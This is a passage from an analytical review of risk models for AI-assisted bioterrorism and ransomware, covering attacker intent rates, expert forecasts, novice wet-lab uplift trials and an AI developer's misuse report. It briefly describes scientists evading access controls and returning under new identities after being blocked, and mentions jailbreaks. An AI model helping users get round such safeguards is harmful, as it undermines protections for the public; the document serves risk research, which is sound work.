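Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but also that the records miss many plots, so he uses the rate of assassination plots. His summary gives that rate as about 0.1, which is about forty times too high and appears to be an arithmetic slip. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, whereas the appendix gives one. The appendix is right, because 32 plots since the Second World War, among an average of 175 million American adults, is roughly one per 400 million person-years.

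The third method starts by estimating how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic. Righetti compares online forums for apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist views with the forums of mainstream movements whose real size pollsters have measured, and arrives at about 450,000 Americans (range 100,000 to 1 million). He then estimates how many of them support violence, how many of those act on it in a given year (between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000, judging by other extremist movements), and how many of those would choose a pandemic (10 to 50%). The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million American adults, or about 0.0005 per million per year. He treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out people who act without an ideology or invent one afterwards.

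Williams and colleagues asked survey respondents what proportion of experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a weapon meant to kill more than 10,000 people. The typical answer was about 10 per million for experts and 0.1 per million for non-experts. Two respondents said one in a thousand. Among the 150,000 biology PhDs alone, that would mean 150 people making such an attempt every year. Righetti calls such answers absurd and suspects that some respondents misread the question.

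### From four methods to one rate

He used his judgement to set central rates of 0.3 per million for people with PhDs, 0.03 for those with STEM bachelor's degrees and 0.01 for everyone else, giving the historical comparisons more weight than the survey.

The rate for STEM bachelors, 0.03, is about midway on a logarithmic scale between the 0.01 from past plots and the 0.1 from other violence. Righetti does not say he took a midpoint. If he did, correcting the assassination figure would lower the rate to about 0.005. The baseline risk would fall by only about a sixth, because PhDs account for most of it, but the risk in the first AI scenario would fall by half. AI would then multiply the risk by about four instead of seven.

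His appendix suggests the rate may be even lower. He averages the historical and belief-based methods and concludes that a given person has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, or 0.001 per million. That is a thirtieth of the rate he uses for STEM bachelors and below his 90% interval for them (0.003 to 0.3 per million).

The rate for PhDs is based on the survey, in which both groups of respondents put PhDs far above everyone else, and on the argument that biologists are more aware of biological attack as an option and more likely to succeed at it. There is no separate historical count for PhDs, but one real case is consistent with a higher rate. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, of sending the deadly anthrax letters of 2001.

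If the published rates apply to everyone in each group, multiplying them by the size of the groups gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 over 30 years. The database has 13 cases over about the same period, few of them meant to cause an epidemic. The rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees is also twice the American rate of public mass shootings. The published rates are therefore plausible only if the great majority of attempts leave no public trace. That is possible, because someone who spends a month failing to grow a virus, unlike a mass shooter, may never come to anyone's attention.

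### Unrecorded plots and waves of attacks

There is some reason to think that many plots never become public. Righetti cites ricin, a poison that has attracted amateurs for decades. About eight incidents have become public in the US this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public count is at least thirty times too low. American state and local police have no duty to report a plot that looks ideological if they handle it themselves, and agencies may prefer to keep a foiled plot quiet.

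The factor of thirty is an opinion, though, and it may not apply to epidemics. Ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so it probably attracts more half-hearted attempts. Government agencies with access to unpublished cases could check the factor, so under-reporting is one of the few sources of uncertainty here that better access to data could reduce.

Even a complete record would leave a lot of uncertainty, because it would contain so few events. If two attempts took place in some period, the usual 90% interval for the expected number runs from 0.36 to 6.3, a factor of 18. If the true number of attempts is also between 1 and 30 times the recorded number, and that range is treated as another 90% interval, the combined interval spans a factor of about 86, assuming the two are independent and log-normal. Righetti chose his hundredfold intervals by judgement, but the small count and under-reporting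 alone produce intervals nearly that wide. His intervals therefore allow little for uncertainty about which past plotters would have wanted an epidemic, and may be slightly too narrow.

Attacks also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and in half of them the attackers were inspired by a movement they had no contact with. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. A quiet 30 years may therefore reflect the lack of a first example to copy. COVID-19 showed how much harm a virus can do, but it does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. One of Righetti's reviewers expected the experience of COVID-19 to put people off such weapons. Another thought that cuts to American science funding might be making radicalisation more likely.

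A threefold rise like the one in the 2010s is small compared with a hundredfold interval. Waves of attacks matter more for interpreting the record, because when attacks inspire other attacks, the events are not independent. The record then contains less information than the simple calculation above assumes.

### Whether ability creates willingness

A deeper problem is that past counts mix willingness with feasibility. Attempts may be rare because almost nobody wants an epidemic. Most terrorists seek attention for a cause, and a contagious disease would kill their own supporters too. Or attempts may be rare because the task is so hard, and some plotters have said so themselves. In that case, the historical rate reflects what people were willing to try when they expected to fail, and it would stop being a guide once AI made success more likely. Lone attackers may be less restrained than organisations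 because they regard fewer people as their own side.

Righetti finds it intuitive that people are less likely to start a year of work with a 1% chance of success than three months of work with a 20% chance. The strength of this effect varies within his estimates. Between STEM bachelors and PhDs, laboratory success rises 20-fold and the intent rate rises tenfold. In the first AI scenario, laboratory success among STEM bachelors rises elevenfold, but their intent rate only doubles.

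The comparison between groups corresponds to

$$R \propto L^{0.77}$$

where $R$ is the intent rate and $L$ is laboratory success. If the same relationship held as AI raised everyone's ability, the intent rate among STEM bachelors would rise about sixfold, and the yearly risk would rise about twentyfold instead of sevenfold. This probably overstates the effect, because PhDs differ from other graduates in more than their chance of success. They also know more about pathogens and have better access to laboratories. Still, the gap between seven and twenty comes entirely from an assumption about psychology that no trial of laboratory skills would test. Some reviewers did not raise the intent rate at all in the AI scenario, and one of them explained that doing so seemed "too speculative".

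Such a link would also affect the ranking of uncertainties, because laboratory success would influence the result both directly and through intent. With the exponent above, laboratory success's share of the log variance for PhDs would rise from just under 10% to about 25%, assuming that the hundredfold interval for intent describes the uncertainty that remains once ability is known.

### The objection that attackers make decisions

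Terrorism risk specialists were arguing about how to estimate intent well before anyone applied quantitative risk models to AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment covering 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack, with a probability on each branch. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices.

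The US National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the model and advised against using it for decisions until DHS had corrected its faults. Some of these were mathematical errors, but the main objection was that the model treated terrorists like a natural hazard. Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist may respond to defences by choosing a less protected target. The review concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

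The reviewers proposed three ways to do this: modeling the terrorist's decision with standard decision-analysis software, using a game-theoretic model, or using a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever is in place. They also wanted to delete the stage that estimated how often terrorists start an attack, which they called "a distracting embellishment". They wanted to delete the stage for repeated attacks too, because they believed every assumption in the model would change after a first attack.

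Leaving out the frequency of attacks makes some sense in a model meant to rank agents, since a single overall frequency would multiply the risk from every agent equally. But a model of AI misuse needs the frequency, because it has to estimate whether more people would attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, criticised the government's assessment for paying little attention to what is known about adversaries' intent and capability, and so giving no indication of how worrying bioterrorism is compared with other threats.

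The assessment's defenders accepted part of the criticism. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed to more than 30 years of experience with the same methods in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine, but acknowledged that applying them to terrorism was new and controversial. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, agreed that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested game theory as an additional tool. But they saw no fundamental difference between an expert's probability for an attack and one for an engineering failure, because both depend on what the expert currently knows. DHS was noncommittal, promising on its website to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

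Brown and Cox (2011) rejected this defence in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Terrorists can research their options before deciding, and conventional risk analysis cannot adequately represent that. Suppose a defender has ten sites to protect and doesn't know which one an attacker would choose. Assigning each site a probability of 10% is reasonable. But an attacker who discovers that one site has a broken alarm will almost certainly choose that site, and a defender who spread the guards evenly will have too few there.

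Much of the disagreement depends on what the probability is used for. An expert can reasonably estimate how many people will attempt an attack next year if defences and technology stay the same, as Righetti's baseline rate does. Using that rate to compare policies is much harder to justify. If safeguards halved laboratory success and the intent rate stayed fixed, risk would halve under his formula. With the link between ability and intent described above, it would fall by a factor of about 3.4. Some of the people who gave up on a virus might turn to bombs instead, in which case total harm would fall by less than harm from epidemics.

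Replacing the intent rate with a model of attackers' decisions wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Such a model would require estimates of what attackers want, what they believe about their chances of success and what else they could do, all of which are about as hard to observe as intent itself. Splitting the uncertainty among three inputs would also make each one look less important than the single rate did.

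The review's summary reports no sensitivity analysis of the DHS model, so it does not show which input mattered most. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from the published results, because DHS gave only relative risks, scaled by a constant it did not disclose. The reviewers found that this made it impossible to reproduce any result.

DHS had asked experts for a probability distribution over each probability, but the National Research Council showed that using only the mean of each distribution would leave the analysis unchanged. A model built that way gives a single figure for expected harm with no interval around it, so there is no spread to divide among parameters when ranking their uncertainty. The figure used for each parameter has to be the mean, which can be well above the median. For PhDs, a median intent rate of 0.3 per million with a hundredfold interval has a mean of about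 0.8, and an expert who supplied only a best guess might well give 0.3.

### What AI developers can observe

AI companies have a source of evidence that earlier modellers lacked, because some would-be attackers may ask their systems for help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons.

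In the first case, Claude's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The filters confined this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a user had a newer model draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how another family of viruses evades the immune system. The fourth and fifth cases involved the computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical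 purposes, and the filters mostly let the work through.

None of these cases is a confirmed attempt to cause harm. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does not assert that they intended any. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Several cases also had links to states, whose intentions are a separate question from a lone attacker's. The cases show that some scientists will evade access controls to get AI help with research that could be dangerous, but not how many people fit the definition of the intent rate.

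The figure in the report that comes closest to a rate needs the same care. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying even the number of dangerous projects by twelve would not give a yearly total, because the sweep counted every project under way that month, including those that began earlier. A project lasting a year would therefore be counted in every monthly sweep.

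The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. In the third case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. After the first case, the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Detection is also selective. Anthropic thinks users who openly state a malicious aim are often less sophisticated. Careful attackers can describe their work as vaccine research, and some researchers may not know what their work is for. Most scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

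Reports like this could still put an upper limit on the intent rate if companies published complete counts. Righetti's central rates imply about 1.8 attempts worldwide over eight months. If a fifth of the people involved used Claude in a recognisable way, Anthropic would have a 70% chance of seeing none of them, so finding none would be only weak evidence that his rates are too high. At the top of the survey range, 100 per million, about 2,000 people with STEM bachelor's degrees would try each year, and under the same assumptions there would be more than 250 for Anthropic to find in eight months. A company that reviewed its records thoroughly and found none could rule out rates that high, though it could not distinguish 0.03 per million from 0.001.

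## How much AI helps: expert forecasts and the trials that tested them

Researchers can measure AI uplift by experiment, but not intent. They give AI to one group and only the internet to another, set both groups the same task, and compare how many succeed. Until 2026, no published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory had more than about ten participants, so modellers had to ask experts to forecast the uplift.

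### What experts expected

Williams and colleagues, whose survey supplied Righetti's laboratory success rates, also asked about total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey and published it in July 2025. It recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. About three-fifths of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey also included 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

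Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had a particular capability. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

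The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably includes more than the effect of the capability. An AI system that did this well in early 2026 would have better successors by 2028, and a sensible forecaster would allow for them. Five is also the ratio of two medians, which can differ from the median of the respondents' own ratios.

Later events give another reason for caution. Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If the forecasts were reliable, the median risk for 2028 should then have moved towards 1.5%. When the institute asked again some months later, the median was still 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The comparison is loose because the panels were different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion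 in damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result, and others may have decided that a high test score meant less than they had thought.

Respondents to the second survey also disagreed widely about the baseline. Of the 77, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap even without the more extreme half of the answers. They almost certainly disagreed less about the effect of AI, although the medians can't prove this because they don't pair each person's two answers. For that disagreement to be as large, something like a quarter of respondents would have to expect AI to have no effect and another quarter would have to expect it to increase the risk more than 200-fold. Nobody with a baseline above 0.5% could expect such an increase, since the probability would exceed 100%.

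### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers, who included Righetti, worked mainly at Active Site, a non-profit that measures how AI affects laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject.

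The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4), Google (Gemini 2.5) and OpenAI (several models, including o3). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks of the trial. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

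Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no protocols. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
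|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not show whether AI more than halved the success rate, more than doubled it or made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

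To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks. They estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But the estimates fit their other evidence, in which the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

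The success rate in the trial was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and a standard approximation gives an interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference. The observed difference was well below the one in the hypothetical trial in GovAI's first AI scenario, where AI adds 10 points to the success rate.

The success rates are also not estimates of $L$, the laboratory success rate in GovAI's model, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let people complete the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and carry out every step in sequence. The ratio of the two groups' rates is less affected by these simplifications than the rates themselves, but AI might help more or less with the parts the trial left out than with those it tested.

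### How much of the failure was the models' fault

The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models might not change the result much.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for another explanation in the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any practical work, a problem that a computer could solve. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. In their final attempts, only 29 used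 a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The multiplier for cloning would then have been about 1.8 instead of 0.9. This calculation is generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Bad advice was therefore at least part of the obstacle in 2025, and newer models can remove that part without anyone becoming more skilful.

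### Forecasts against the result

Parry and colleagues had asked their 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result before it was known. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
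| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. Forecasters again disagreed more about the baseline than about the effect of AI. The virologists' median forecast for unaided novices was nearly four times the superforecasters', while the AI multipliers implied by the two groups' medians differed by a factor of only 1.5.

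Respondents to the first survey underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, while respondents to the second overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Given o3's early result, a risk model that converts test scores directly into attackers' success rates would have predicted an uplift that did not appear in the trial.

The people who predicted the trial best gave somewhat lower estimates of the overall risk. Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known answers to identify the most accurate fifth, which was 15 people. This group's median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But even people who were right about how much AI would help novices disagreed widely about the danger, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

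Few respondents changed their minds much after learning the result. Three months after the first round, 65 respondents answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers to the questions about future trials narrowed substantially, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing.

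Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming trial result would imply. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group (a fivefold uplift), the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. In these answers, risk rises much more slowly than laboratory success.

GovAI's model shows one way this could happen. In its baseline, people without PhDs account for about 26% of expected attacks. Multiplying their laboratory success by five, without changing that of PhDs, would multiply total attacks by 0.74 + 5 × 0.26, or about 2. That is close to the forecasters' answer, but the match may be a coincidence because the forecasters were also counting accidents.

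The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters seem too confident, because the trial couldn't measure even the 2025 figure that precisely, and the later analysis of the cloning task suggests that better advice alone could make a substantial difference.

### Written tasks, and people with more training

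AI helped novices far more on tasks that involved no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did the longer tasks either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also used in the laboratory trial.

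Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4, so a modeller who multiplied success probability by 4.16 would overstate the measured effect.

On three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with its safeguards.

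Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the difference between 3.4 and 1.3 has little to do with progress in AI and more likely comes from the different tasks. The right multiplier for a risk model depends on how much of an attacker's difficulty is intellectual and how much is practical, and specialists disagree about that.

Planning an attack is also written work, but the evidence of uplift there is weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The trial found no material uplift among the 139 participants in biology, whose plans were not tested in practice.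 Uplift counted as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one, so the trial could have missed a small improvement.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. The direct evidence on trained biologists comes mostly from AI developers, and all of it concerns written work. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. AI raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic reported that access to Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied PhD-level biologists' scores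 on a virus reconstruction task by 1.97. In a 2026 trial, which Anthropic described when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 64% with AI and 37% without, a multiplier of 1.7, though none of their plans was fully workable. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience in biology changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but this was a weak test because all their participants were close to beginners.

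No published laboratory trial seems to have tested trained biologists, or anyone using a model released after August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tested how well models working by themselves interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It did not test whether a beginner using the same models would do better at the bench.

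Trials struggle to keep up with new models because they are slow and expensive. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to an essay by one of its authors for the research organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The author proposes two such trials a year, each covering several models, but warns that trials with experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define for new work with no established protocol to check it against.

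### The width of the multiplier

These results give a rough range for the AI multiplier on novices' laboratory success. The table gives the trial's 95% intervals as 90% intervals, to match the other parameters, and adds two wider ranges for models that no trial has tested. One runs up to 5, near the top of the interval for the computer-based tasks, which assumes that AI can help as much with practical work as with written work. The other runs up to 11, the multiplier for people with STEM bachelor's degrees in GovAI's first AI scenario. The lower end stays at 0.75 in both, although a newer model would probably do better.

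The last two columns combine each range with two independent parameters that each have a hundredfold interval, such as intent and severity in GovAI's model. If the multiplier were known exactly, those two parameters would give an interval of about 670-fold.

| Basis for the range | Multiplier | Width | Multiplier's share of log variance | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, results from all tasks pooled | 0.76 to 2.1 | 2.8-fold | 2% | 730-fold |
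| Laboratory trial, completion of core tasks only | 0.29 to 2.2 | 7.4-fold | 9% | 910-fold |
| Later models, up to the effect on computer-based tasks | 0.75 to 5 | 7-fold | 8% | 880-fold |
| Later models, up to GovAI's first AI scenario | 0.75 to 11 | 15-fold | 15% | 1,150-fold |

Even the widest of these ranges accounts for only 15% of the log variance, while intent and severity account for more than 40% each. A perfect trial would at best narrow the combined interval from 1,150-fold to 670-fold. For mid-2025 models, it would make almost no difference.

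These shares describe uncertainty about total risk. The multiplier matters far more for estimating how much risk AI adds. With a multiplier of 0.76, AI makes novices slightly less dangerous, and with a multiplier of 11, it makes them a major new source of risk, whatever the baseline. A company deciding whether to release a model may care mainly about this added risk, in which case a trial is well worth its cost.

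The laboratory trial also tested only people like the model's attackers without PhDs, who account for about a quarter of expected attacks in GovAI's baseline. If AI changed nothing else, a multiplier between 0.76 and 2.1 for this group would change total risk by a factor of only 0.94 to 1.3. Doubling the success of attackers with PhDs would raise total risk by about 74%, compared with 26% for doubling everyone else's, but nobody has measured the multiplier for PhDs in a laboratory.

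A trial also cannot show whether more people would attempt an attack if they expected to succeed, how they would get materials, or how many people would die. Even if a perfect experiment measured the multiplier exactly, forecasters in the lowest quarter of baseline estimates would still differ from those in the highest quarter by a factor of at least 200 on the total risk.

Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has almost no record of sophisticated modern attack attempts, which could otherwise help narrow that gap. Expert panels therefore have to reason about attacks that have never happened, whereas cybersecurity panels can check their estimates against decades of recorded vulnerabilities and breaches.

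## Ransomware against smaller firms: where nine cybersecurity experts disagreed

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and criminals have used it against thousands of companies. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI built nine cyber scenarios but asked human experts about AI's effect on only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts disagreed widely about how many attacks there would be and how much damage each would do, even though they had many past attacks to draw on.

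### The scenario without AI

The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million to spend. That puts them at OC3 on a five-step scale of operational capacity, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5). They get their ransomware from a larger criminal service and share the proceeds with it. Their victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in yearly revenue.

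Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 aims. They counted an aim as a step only if failing at it would end the attack, and they did not ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. That left six steps and four quantities to ask the experts about.

| Parameter | Baseline | Largest possible AI multiplier |
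|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 (90% interval 1 to 40) | no limit |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | no limit |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 1.7 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 1.4 |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 1.5 |
| Locking the victim's systems | 80% | 1.25 |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 3.3 |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | no limit |
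| Victim's recovery costs | estimated separately | no limit |

With these central values, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year. About 220 get through the first five steps, and about 66 victims pay a total of $36 million, not including recovery costs.

The number of groups is the less certain of the two counts, with a 40-fold interval. Murray and colleagues started from an assumed 700 criminal affiliates worldwide, then estimated what share are groups of this size, attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. To get the two ends of the interval, they set the first three shares all low or all high. If each share's range were a 90% interval and the shares were independent, the combined interval would be only about ninefold, and the parameter's log variance would fall by about two-thirds. But they allowed for no uncertainty in the figure of 700,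 which rests on guesses about how many affiliates each ransomware service has.

The attempt rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person group has time for about 150 attacks a year, while a calculation from known successful attacks gave 350. They also found a claim of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Spread over the 3,000 or so people they believe work as affiliates, that would be more than 160,000 attempts each, so the figure probably includes every automated scan or phishing email. A modeller could use that definition and still get the right total, because the success probability would be proportionally lower, but the uncertainty would be divided differently between attempt rate and success probability.

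### From benchmark tasks to attack parameters

To estimate AI uplift, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems as a measure of what the attackers' AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the researchers built one mainly from language models' judgements and had an expert check part of it.

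They linked each parameter to one benchmark and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from it. For each task, experts estimated the parameter assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve that task and all the easier ones. With ten parameters and five tasks each, that made 50 estimates per round.

The benchmark tasks are often only weakly related to the parameters that experts used them to estimate. For example, experts estimated the size of ransoms from the hardest Cybench puzzle an AI system could solve, although solving a cryptography puzzle has little to do with negotiating a payment. Many found it hard to draw conclusions about extortion from such tasks.

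Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every estimate, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates. The process took about eight weeks and cost around $10,000.

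The next step was to turn each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues used beta distributions, which always lie between 0 and 1. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$, a maximum $b$ and a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A PERT distribution has a hard upper limit, so it is a poor fit for parameters with rare, extreme values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is probably one of these parameters, and suggest modeling the extremes separately in future work.

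Since each run of the Monte Carlo simulation uses the distributions of one expert, picked at random, the spread of the combined result has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln H) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\ln H \mid \text{expert})] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[\ln H \mid \text{expert}])$$

The first term is the experts' average uncertainty about their own estimates, and the second is their disagreement with one another. If each expert had a tenfold interval for yearly harm, and the experts' central estimates were spread just as widely, the combined interval would be about 26-fold. A parameter can therefore add a lot of uncertainty when experts disagree about its value, even if each of them feels sure of it.

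Some of the experts were probably overconfident. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider interval, so Murray and colleagues measured how strongly each expert's interval width correlated with their distance from the other estimates. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert also gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

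### Quantities and probabilities

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Some experts thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by a ransomware service, not technical skill. One service had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware, or expected existing groups to turn to smaller firms. The experts also disagreed about the attempt rate. Some pointed out that AI could do much of the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want to attract attention by attacking more often. A benchmark score does not resolve these disagreements, because they depend on how criminals organise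 themselves and what risks they accept.

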